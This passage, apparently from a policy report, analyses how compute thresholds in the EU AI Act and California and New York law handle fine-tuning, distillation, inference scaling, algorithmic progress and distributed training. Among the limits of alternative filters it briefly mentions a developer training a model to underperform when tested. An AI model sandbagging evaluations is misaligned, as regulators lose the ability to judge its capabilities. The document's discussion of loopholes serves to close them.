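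Low-precision training doesn't reduce the count under any of these laws. Unlike TPP, a training threshold gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches to 8 bits still reports the same number. But a hardware estimate can be wrong, because a chip has a different peak speed in each format. DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800-hours for V3, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. Assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak would give 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than double the 6ND figure, but they achieved about 17 per cent. A law that accepts hardware estimates should therefore require the provider to measure utilisation against the same peak speed used in the formula.

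Neither wording covers analog training, so the laws would count only the digital steps around the array. The 6ND formula still gives a usable figure, since it depends on the model and its data, not on the hardware. Legislators could adopt it by counting the operations that a conventional digital computer would need for the same training. The gap is harmless for now because nobody has trained a large language model on analog chips.

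### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on more specialised data. The executive order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) showed how a developer could use this gap by training a model to just below the threshold, then continuing on general data and calling the rest fine-tuning.

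One proposal would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. The figure comes from a published scaling law in which prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Error varies by about 1 per cent between runs, so a researcher needs it to fall by about 2 per cent to be confident that the improvement is real. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent.

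Later laws took a simpler approach. The EU Act counts "cumulative" computation, which includes fine-tuning according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act). California adds the computation used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive) or other material modification to that of the original run. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act does much the same.

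Pistillo and Villalobos objected that counting all training compute would include routine fine-tuning, which typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, the main run on general data. That was a fair description in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into training after that run. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had spent more than 10 per cent of V3.2's pre-training cost on later training, and xAI indicated that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used about as much compute as pre-training. A rule that counts all training compute is also harder to manipulate than one with a percentage cutoff, because a developer gains nothing by stopping later training at, say, 14 per cent of pre-training compute.

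Responsibility is less clear when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission treats the second company as the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Without a rule like this, everyone who adapted a copy of Llama 3.1 405B would have the duties of a frontier developer.

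But the fraction leaves gaps for models just below the threshold and for very large ones. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold, but the addition is only 22 per cent of the original, so neither company is clearly the provider of a model with systemic risk. Starting from the same 9 × 10²⁴ model, five companies that each added 30 per cent to the compute of the model they received would bring the total to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ without any of them exceeding a third. A company could also spend 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, modifying a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ and remain below a third. The Commission calls the fraction "indicative", so it could depart from it in such cases. A firmer rule would make the modifying company responsible if it used either a third of the original compute or more than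 10²⁵ operations itself, and would add up successive modifications.

California has a similar gap. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to someone else's model of 9 × 10²⁵, the total is above 10²⁶, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The company that added training used only a fifth of it, and the original developer stayed below the threshold, so probably neither has any duties. New York's definition excludes companies that only use or host others' models, or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It would be reasonable to keep that exclusion while covering a company that knowingly pushes a model over the threshold.

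### Distillation and synthetic data

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn more from these outputs than from the same amount of ordinary text, so it needs less training to reach a given performance. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce training compute by at most about tenfold. In the experiments they plot, the best distilled models reduced it 2.5-fold compared with models trained without a teacher.

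The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but includes the "forward passes" used to generate synthetic training data, meaning the operations a model performs to write the text. The developer must also count the compute spent on text it rejects, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

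This exception seems to let a developer bring a training run under the threshold without changing the model. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose its developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write 5 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion for the student's training set. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so generating the data adds 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. If the developer puts the synthetic data online before training, the count seems to drop back to 6.3 × 10²⁴. The exception should apply only to data that somebody else generated and published.

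New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this clause along with the cost thresholds. California's law never had such a clause. A student model trained from scratch isn't a modification of its teacher, so neither state's law clearly counts the compute used to train the teacher. Neither law mentions synthetic data, though both list what the count "shall include" without saying that the list is complete.

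Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes. A law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ operations in Europe and 10²⁵ in the United States. Covering every student would include models small enough to run on a phone, which have little of the teacher's ability. Lowering the threshold tenfold assumes the largest reduction in operations in every case; at the 60 per cent reduction in their graph, the equivalent European threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴. New York's deleted clause was better drafted than either proposal because its minimum cost excluded small students. But a dollar buys more computation each year, so a minimum number of operations would last longer than a minimum cost.

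They also discuss a teacher model that the developer never releases. California's law still covers this developer, because training the teacher is enough to make it a frontier developer, but the student needs no transparency report. The EU's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, so they may not apply to an unreleased teacher. This possible gap is the stronger reason for a distillation clause in Europe.

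### Expanded models

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and continuing training. The larger model starts with what the smaller one learned, and in published experiments this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train it from scratch.

The EU's cumulative count deals with part of the problem. The European Commission says a provider that reuses existing weights must include the compute used to produce them. A model that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations before expansion and 5 × 10²⁴ afterwards therefore counts as 1.1 × 10²⁵. California's phrase "other material modifications" should lead to the same result when one developer does both rounds of training.

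The count still leaves out the compute that expansion saves. Expansion could use 9 × 10²⁴ operations in total to produce a model as capable as an ordinary one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the thresholds for expanded models, to 5 × 10²⁴ in Europe and 5 × 10²⁵ in the United States, or more cautiously lower them to 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. But most of the experiments behind these figures used small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the savings may differ for frontier models. A special threshold for expansion would also be hard to justify when other efficient training methods have none. Expansion is one of many ways to reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and a regulator can respond to all of them by revising the general threshold.

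### Inference below the threshold

*Beyond Training* says that neither the EU Act nor the executive order addresses inference, and California's list of training activities doesn't mention it either. Inference during development can still count. The EU's general rule includes the compute a model uses to generate answers for reinforcement learning, because that compute contributes to the model's capabilities. California names reinforcement learning explicitly.

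Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that heavy use of inference could make training thresholds entirely ineffective. Earlier research found that using ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as increasing pre-training by a factor of between 3 and 10. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to a 10^0.7-fold (about fivefold) increase in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations, or roughly 10²⁷. Its training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with far more compute than the American threshold.

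Ord recognises that the extra inference may not be useful. Many techniques stop improving beyond a certain amount of computation, and raising that limit takes research. The gains are also largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. But laboratories were already raising the limits when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model benefiting from 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

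In mathematics, evidence from 2025 supports the argument. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's original training. Total training compute was still around a third of the European threshold. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and it solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 39.2 per cent for V3 and 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Some of the gain over V3 came from the extra training rather than from inference.

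DeepSeekMath-V2, released that November, used inference much more heavily. It was based on a later version of the same model, whose pre-training had taken roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best over up to 16 rounds. It reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The plateau for proofs was evidently much higher than a year earlier.

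This is much weaker evidence about dangerous abilities in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require an experiment. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶, but gives this as an illustration, not a measurement. Developers have also kept increasing training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10²⁶ at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Thresholds therefore still identify the largest training projects, though they miss some capable smaller models.

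Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into its training equivalent and adding it to the count. They estimate that for general tasks, 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference can replace a hundredfold increase in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run at 1,000 times the normal level would count as 10²⁶. But the developer can't know this figure when it has to notify the regulator. One customer might ask the model for a single answer and another for a thousand, so the same weights would be below the threshold for the first customer and above it for the second. Ord similarly objects that such a rule would regulate how people use a model, whereas the present thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models.

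Ord instead suggests a two-part threshold, which would cover all models above 10²⁶ operations of pre-training, and also those above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Training for long reasoning has also become routine since early 2025, so the second part would now cover far more models than it might have then, and in practice would be close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴.

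A lower threshold would be easier to justify if it only required providers to report information. The EU Act already classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. But a provider that trained its model from scratch has to notify the Commission only if the training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission may not learn about a qualifying model below that threshold. A new rule could require providers of reasoning models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations to report test results at the highest inference setting they offer, and also at a fixed multiple of that setting if the model's weights are public. The Commission could then designate the few models that matched the most advanced ones, and the rest would have no further duties.

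## Algorithmic progress and the falling cost of a given capability

Some AI laws use thresholds based on the number of operations used in training, but developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given capability because they keep improving model designs, data and training methods. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations therefore misses more and more of the models that legislators meant to cover. The rate is uncertain, with estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency ranging from about twofold to sixtyfold.

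### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

E = C × A(t)

C is the number of operations in the run. A(t) is the factor by which better methods have cut the operations needed for the same performance. If efficiency improves g-fold every year, A(t) = gᵗ, and a capability that took C₀ operations at the reference date takes only

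C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. A legal threshold T limits C and ignores A, so a developer who stays just below it can use effective compute of up to T × gᵗ. If efficiency has tripled every year since the EU adopted its threshold in June 2024, a run of 10²⁵ operations in December 2026 is worth about 1.6 × 10²⁶ by the standards of that time.

The same equation gives the time it takes for a capability to become cheaper, t = log(C₀ ÷ C) ÷ log g. For a capability that first needed 10²⁶ operations:

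| Efficiency gain per year | Years until it needs 10²⁵ | Years until it needs 10²⁴ | Years until it needs 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If the computation needed for a capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations, work that took 100,000 H100s a month would take 1,000 H100s a month. The price falls even further because chips also improve. Heim and Leonie Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the hardware for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the same capability would cost about $175,000 after 4.2 years.

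### How researchers measure the rate

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which prediction error depends on the model's size, the amount of training data and the year of publication. Any improvement over time that size and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's summary of the study, also titled *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adds that growth in compute still mattered more than better algorithms over the decade.

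Prediction error leaves out much of what users care about, so other researchers have turned to benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the price of running a model with a given benchmark score. It looks only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the estimate by Ho and colleagues and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures imply halving times of between six and eight months, but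 their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because *The Price of Progress* measures inference. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which may not save any training compute.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Barnett works. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on a general index of model capability. For each score, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. Averaging these lines, with weights chosen by judgement, gives a yearly fall of 1.76 powers of ten, or nearly sixtyfold, in the compute needed to reach a given score. MIRI's range is 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

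A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, objected that a few inefficient models drive this result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 reached high scores by using a lot of compute, so almost any later model with the same score looks like a large advance. For example, a developer might use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a score that the best available methods could have reached with 10²⁶. If those methods improve threefold over the next year, an efficient rival needs only 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the measured gain is fifteenfold instead of threefold.

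The objection is probably right about the pace of research, but the fifteenfold figure still matters to a regulator who wants to know how soon others will be able to copy the first dangerous model. The wasteful developer's excess can disappear only once, so the next year's gain in this example would be threefold again. Sixtyfold is therefore more believable for the first year after a capability appears than for several years in a row. Other developers can also distil the first model, which speeds up copying without making the next one easier to build.

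### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the gains. They calculated that the rate Ho and colleagues found implies a total improvement of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They first trained small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements and the Transformer itself made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the main earlier design. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and sparse models brought the total to about 76-fold.

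Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023, and got a 352-fold advantage. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a change in how developers used extra compute. They had put most of it into larger models until DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that they should increase model size and training data equally. With smaller improvements included, the total gain was about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and the new split of compute made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

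A simple formula shows why an advantage can grow this way. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ with the old method and C⁻ᵇ with the new one, where b is larger than a. A developer who switches methods can then divide the compute by

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If the exponent 1 − a/b is 0.2, the saving grows 2.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues had considered changes of this kind, but their data suggested that the effect was negligible, so their main model left it out. Ho has since largely accepted Gundlach's point about the method.

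The 352-fold figure should be treated with caution. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest test model takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers five powers of ten. A small error in either exponent would change the answer greatly, and few researchers have tuned LSTMs for large runs. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models became common. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large scales. That conclusion is too strong for AI as a whole, though the experiments are good evidence of a difference between LSTMs and Transformers.

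If the finding holds, it should worry small developers more than it should reassure regulators. A developer with 10¹⁶ operations gained perhaps 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over the same time. Regulatory thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations apply at the high end of the range, where Gundlach and colleagues find the largest gains.

There may still be a minimum amount of compute that a given capability requires, however good algorithms become. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only a developer with enough compute to use them. Suppose that A is now 10²² and a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations. As A rises, the compute needed falls until both reach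 10²⁴, and further improvements save nothing. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would then cover that capability indefinitely. But the paper also suggests that the historical pattern may have arisen because researchers kept getting more compute and so found methods suited to large scales. Developers restricted to small clusters would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work at that scale.

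Scale dependence also makes effective compute hard to use in law, because the measured improvement depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of sparse Transformers trained with steadily more compute. These models improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. Heim and Koessler had already advised regulators not to use effective compute. Researchers haven't agreed which performance test to use or when to apply it, and an outside body would need a developer's trade secrets to check the figure.

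### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs help small developers and leading laboratories at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends, f_h converts the money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. The investment needed for a given performance therefore falls, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed investment also buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

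Suppose a leading laboratory can use up to 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a company 10²⁴ and a university group 10²². At first, a certain capability requires all 10²⁶, so only the laboratory can train a model that has it. If efficiency triples every year and everyone has access to the improvements, the company can train such a model after 4.2 years and the university group after 8.4. After 4.2 years, the laboratory's 10²⁶ operations achieve as much as 10²⁸ would have at the original efficiency, and the laboratory has probably discovered new capabilities.

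The leading developers' advantage has grown because they have raised their spending much faster than everyone else. They also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about that of GPT-4 in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that secrecy could slow smaller developers considerably, but that they would still catch up in the long run if some progress reached the whole field. Publishing a model's weights helps smaller developers, because they can then use the model without training it themselves.

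Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. A frontier rule is meant to cover the most advanced current models, so its threshold has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year. A rule about a fixed danger, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, is meant to cover every model with that ability, so its threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. Starting from 10²⁵ in June 2024, a frontier threshold would by now be about 3.2 × 10²⁶, and a fixed-danger threshold would be about 6.4 × 10²³ if efficiency has tripled every year. The two differ by a factor of 500, and the European threshold has stayed between them.

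A frontier rule with a fixed compute threshold covers too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Many of those models will be well behind the leaders. A fixed-danger rule with a fixed threshold covers too few models, and lowering the threshold brings in developers with far less money to spend on compliance. Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma. They read the EU Act as a frontier rule because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues want to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. That makes sense if the Act is a frontier rule, but it would be a mistake if the aim were to catch every model as capable as the best ones of 2024.

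Algorithmic progress has the same ambiguous effect on export controls. When both sides share a better algorithm, the United States keeps its lead in hardware, but Chinese developers can do more with the chips they already own.

Pilz and colleagues focus mainly on the delay between the discovery of a dangerous capability and wider access to it. The large developers will probably discover these capabilities first, and governments can use the delay to prepare. In the example above, the company is 4.2 years behind at 3× a year and little more than one year behind at 60×. The leaders can also use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. This works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence. Even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. A lead also becomes less useful if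 performance approaches a ceiling, because the followers keep improving while the leaders barely do.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker adds that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the American threshold of 10²⁶, so the rule addressed imagined future models and ignored the harms of existing ones.

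*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, whose research lab Hooker then headed, argues that compute doesn't determine capability, since data quality, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without a larger training run. The paper adds that capability doesn't determine risk, which also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model.

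Cohere's main evidence for the claim about capability is that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates with more than 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10²³ operations and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as many. Even so, Meta achieved this saving within eight months of Falcon's release, which supports Hooker's point that a compute threshold can go out of date quickly.

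The claim about risk is harder to answer. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed only about 10²⁰ operations, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Any threshold for general-purpose models would be far too high to cover a tool that needs so little compute.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. But they argue that a threshold is only meant as a first filter, and that tests of the model should then determine what its developer must do. They compare such a filter to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. The number of users is a sensible way to choose which platforms to check,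 even though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

They also argue that the alternatives to compute are worse filters. A developer can't test a model's capabilities before training it, and may choose favourable tests or train the model to underperform when tested. A developer could also cut compute to avoid regulation, but that makes the model worse.

The reply works well against the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. If later tests show that a model is safe, the developer has lost some time and money, and the regulator can lift the extra duties. The reply is much less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get those tests. Algorithmic progress makes it more common every year for thresholds to miss such models. Heim and Koessler suggest that other laws can deal with some low-compute models. The European Commission can also designate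 smaller models, but this helps only if the Commission hears about them.

The European rule also does more than filter models, because providers must reduce risks and secure the model as soon as they pass the threshold. Heim and Koessler think that codes of practice could adjust these duties to each model's test results, which would bring the law closer to their design. The American state laws are closer to that design in one respect, because they mostly require reports, but they give developers no way to show that a model is harmless.

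### The closing-window argument

A ban cannot tolerate the mistakes that a first filter can. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett considers an international ban on large training runs that would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Small clusters would remain unmonitored, so the ban would work only if nobody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one.

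Algorithmic progress weakens such an agreement in two ways. In monitored data centres, permitted training runs eventually become able to produce a dangerous model, so the parties have to keep lowering the threshold. Elsewhere, clusters that were once too small to train such a model become large enough, so inspectors have to find and monitor ever smaller ones. In Barnett's limiting case, someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, and controlling compute would probably be infeasible. Unlike smuggled chips, which can in principle be found again, a published method can't be withdrawn, and Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

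Suppose that a dangerous capability initially takes 10²⁶ operations and that the agreement allows unmonitored clusters of up to 100 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, such a cluster performs 10²⁴ operations in about 290 days. It could produce the dangerous model in that time after 4.2 years if algorithmic progress divides the required compute by 3 each year, or after 1.1 years if it divides it by 60. At the slower rate, the parties would have to start lowering the limit after 4.2 years to prevent this. The limit would have to fall to 33 chips one year after that, 11 after two years, four after three, and a single chip a little over a year later.

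The consumer-GPU case is further away. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations in a year at 40 per cent of its peak. Bringing 10²⁶ operations down to that level would take about eight and a half years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, four at 10× and a little over two at 60×. Memory is a separate obstacle, because the card has 24 gigabytes and standard training methods need around 16 bytes for each parameter. A model of more than about 1.5 billion parameters doesn't fit unless the developer moves data to slower memory, so researchers would have to shrink the model as well as the number of operations. The argument is therefore persuasive about the direction of change, but it doesn't establish whether a government has two years or ten. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and recommends acting early for that reason.

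The calculation also assumes that progress continues at the same rate after the agreement starts. Barnett expects that governments would need to restrict AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. Inspectors could track the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state may refuse to open its classified programmes. If AI systems can do the research, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

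Such restrictions would matter less if finding better algorithms required large amounts of compute, because the ban on large runs would then slow algorithmic progress too. Gundlach and colleagues think this is possible. An improvement that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so a researcher without a large cluster could easily discard it.

The two changes that mattered most in their study took very different amounts of compute to develop. Google's researchers trained the larger version of the original Transformer in three and a half days on eight GPUs, a machine that no plausible agreement would have prohibited in 2017. DeepMind developed the Chinchilla recipe by training over 400 models, some with more than 16 billion parameters. The recipe corrected an earlier OpenAI scaling law that was wrong partly because it relied on small models. A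 compute limit could have delayed that correction for years, but it improved compute efficiency only 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets, compared with 352-fold for the Transformer.

*Compute requirements for algorithmic innovation in frontier AI models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. A developer limited to eight H100s could have produced about half of them. This count doesn't measure how much each innovation contributed, and the other half might include the most valuable ones. It also doesn't show whether researchers could have recognised the value of a small-scale discovery if nobody had been allowed to test it in a large run.

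Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument that compute bottlenecks algorithmic progress suggestive but the evidence shaky, and describes plausible ways for automated researchers to get around such a bottleneck. A government planning a long pause should therefore expect a ban on large runs to slow algorithmic progress somewhat, but relying on the ban to stop it would be reckless.

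## Training spread across many sites and the definition of a cluster

Unlike most algorithmic improvements, low-communication training leaves the number of operations a model needs roughly unchanged. It removes the need for fast links between all the chips, so a developer can train one model on groups of chips in different cities or countries. A rule about a "cluster" or a "data centre" therefore has to specify when machines in separate places count as one.

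### How low-communication training works

In conventional large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step they average their corrections to the model, so the copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of 16-bit corrections takes up 20 gigabytes, and sending it over an internet link of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. The calculation between exchanges may take only 20 or 30 seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

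DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets the groups work alone for longer. Each group starts from the shared weights θ, trains on its own data for several hundred steps and arrives at its own weights θᵢ. The groups then exchange the differences and move the shared weights towards their average:

θ(new) = θ − η × average of (θ − θᵢ)

The number η sets the size of the move, and the full method also carries over part of the previous move. In DeepMind's first tests, on models of up to 400 million parameters, eight groups that exchanged updates every 500 steps did about as well as groups that synchronised at every step. Later versions send the update in pieces while training continues, round its numbers to 4 bits or fewer, or send only the few per cent of changes that matter most.

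Each group still needs enough memory for a full copy of the model, and the chips inside a group still need fast links to one another. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) stress in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the method changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful new technique themselves. They also think chip export controls will remain relevant.

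### Public runs and projections

The best-documented training runs over the internet come from start-ups. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on groups of eight H100s spread across three continents. Covenant AI finished training Covenant-72B in March 2026, using a blockchain to record contributions and letting participants join without approval.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
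| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Training compute (6ND) | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Hardware at any one time | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | Up to about 20 groups of eight B200s |
| Share of time spent computing | 83 to 96% | About 94% |
| Share of the EU threshold | 0.6% | 4.8% |

INTELLECT-1's groups computed for 38 minutes between exchanges. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the groups were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were on three continents, which accounts for the range in the table. Covenant's groups spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

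These percentages measure how little time the chips wasted, not how much the model learned from each operation. Kryś and colleagues note that the early internet-trained models did worse on benchmarks than conventional models of similar size, though the developers mainly wanted to show that such runs were possible. Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Prime Intellect itself used 512 H200s in a conventional cluster for INTELLECT-3, its large model of late 2025.

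Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones. Compute for internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would close in five years, but Epoch AI thinks catching up would take an extraordinary amount of hardware. Starting from Covenant-72B, 20-fold annual growth would take an internet run past the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a year, around spring 2027. That extrapolation is based on a handful of runs. One well-funded project could bring the date forward, and a lack of contributors could delay it for years.

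### Supercomputers, clusters and linked data centres

American rules have defined a large collection of machines in three ways since 2022. The last row of the table shows about how many H100s would reach each limit.

| | Supercomputer (export rules, 2022) | Computing cluster (Executive Order 14110, 2023) | Data centre supplying remote access (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
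| Location | Within 41,600 cubic feet | One data centre | One data centre, or several if "linked" |
| Network | No minimum speed | More than 100 gigabits per second | Sites networked to work as a whole |
| Main consequence | Licence to supply items for such a machine in China | Report to the government | Licence to supply the chips |
| H100s needed | About 1,500 | About 25,000 to 101,000 | 758 |

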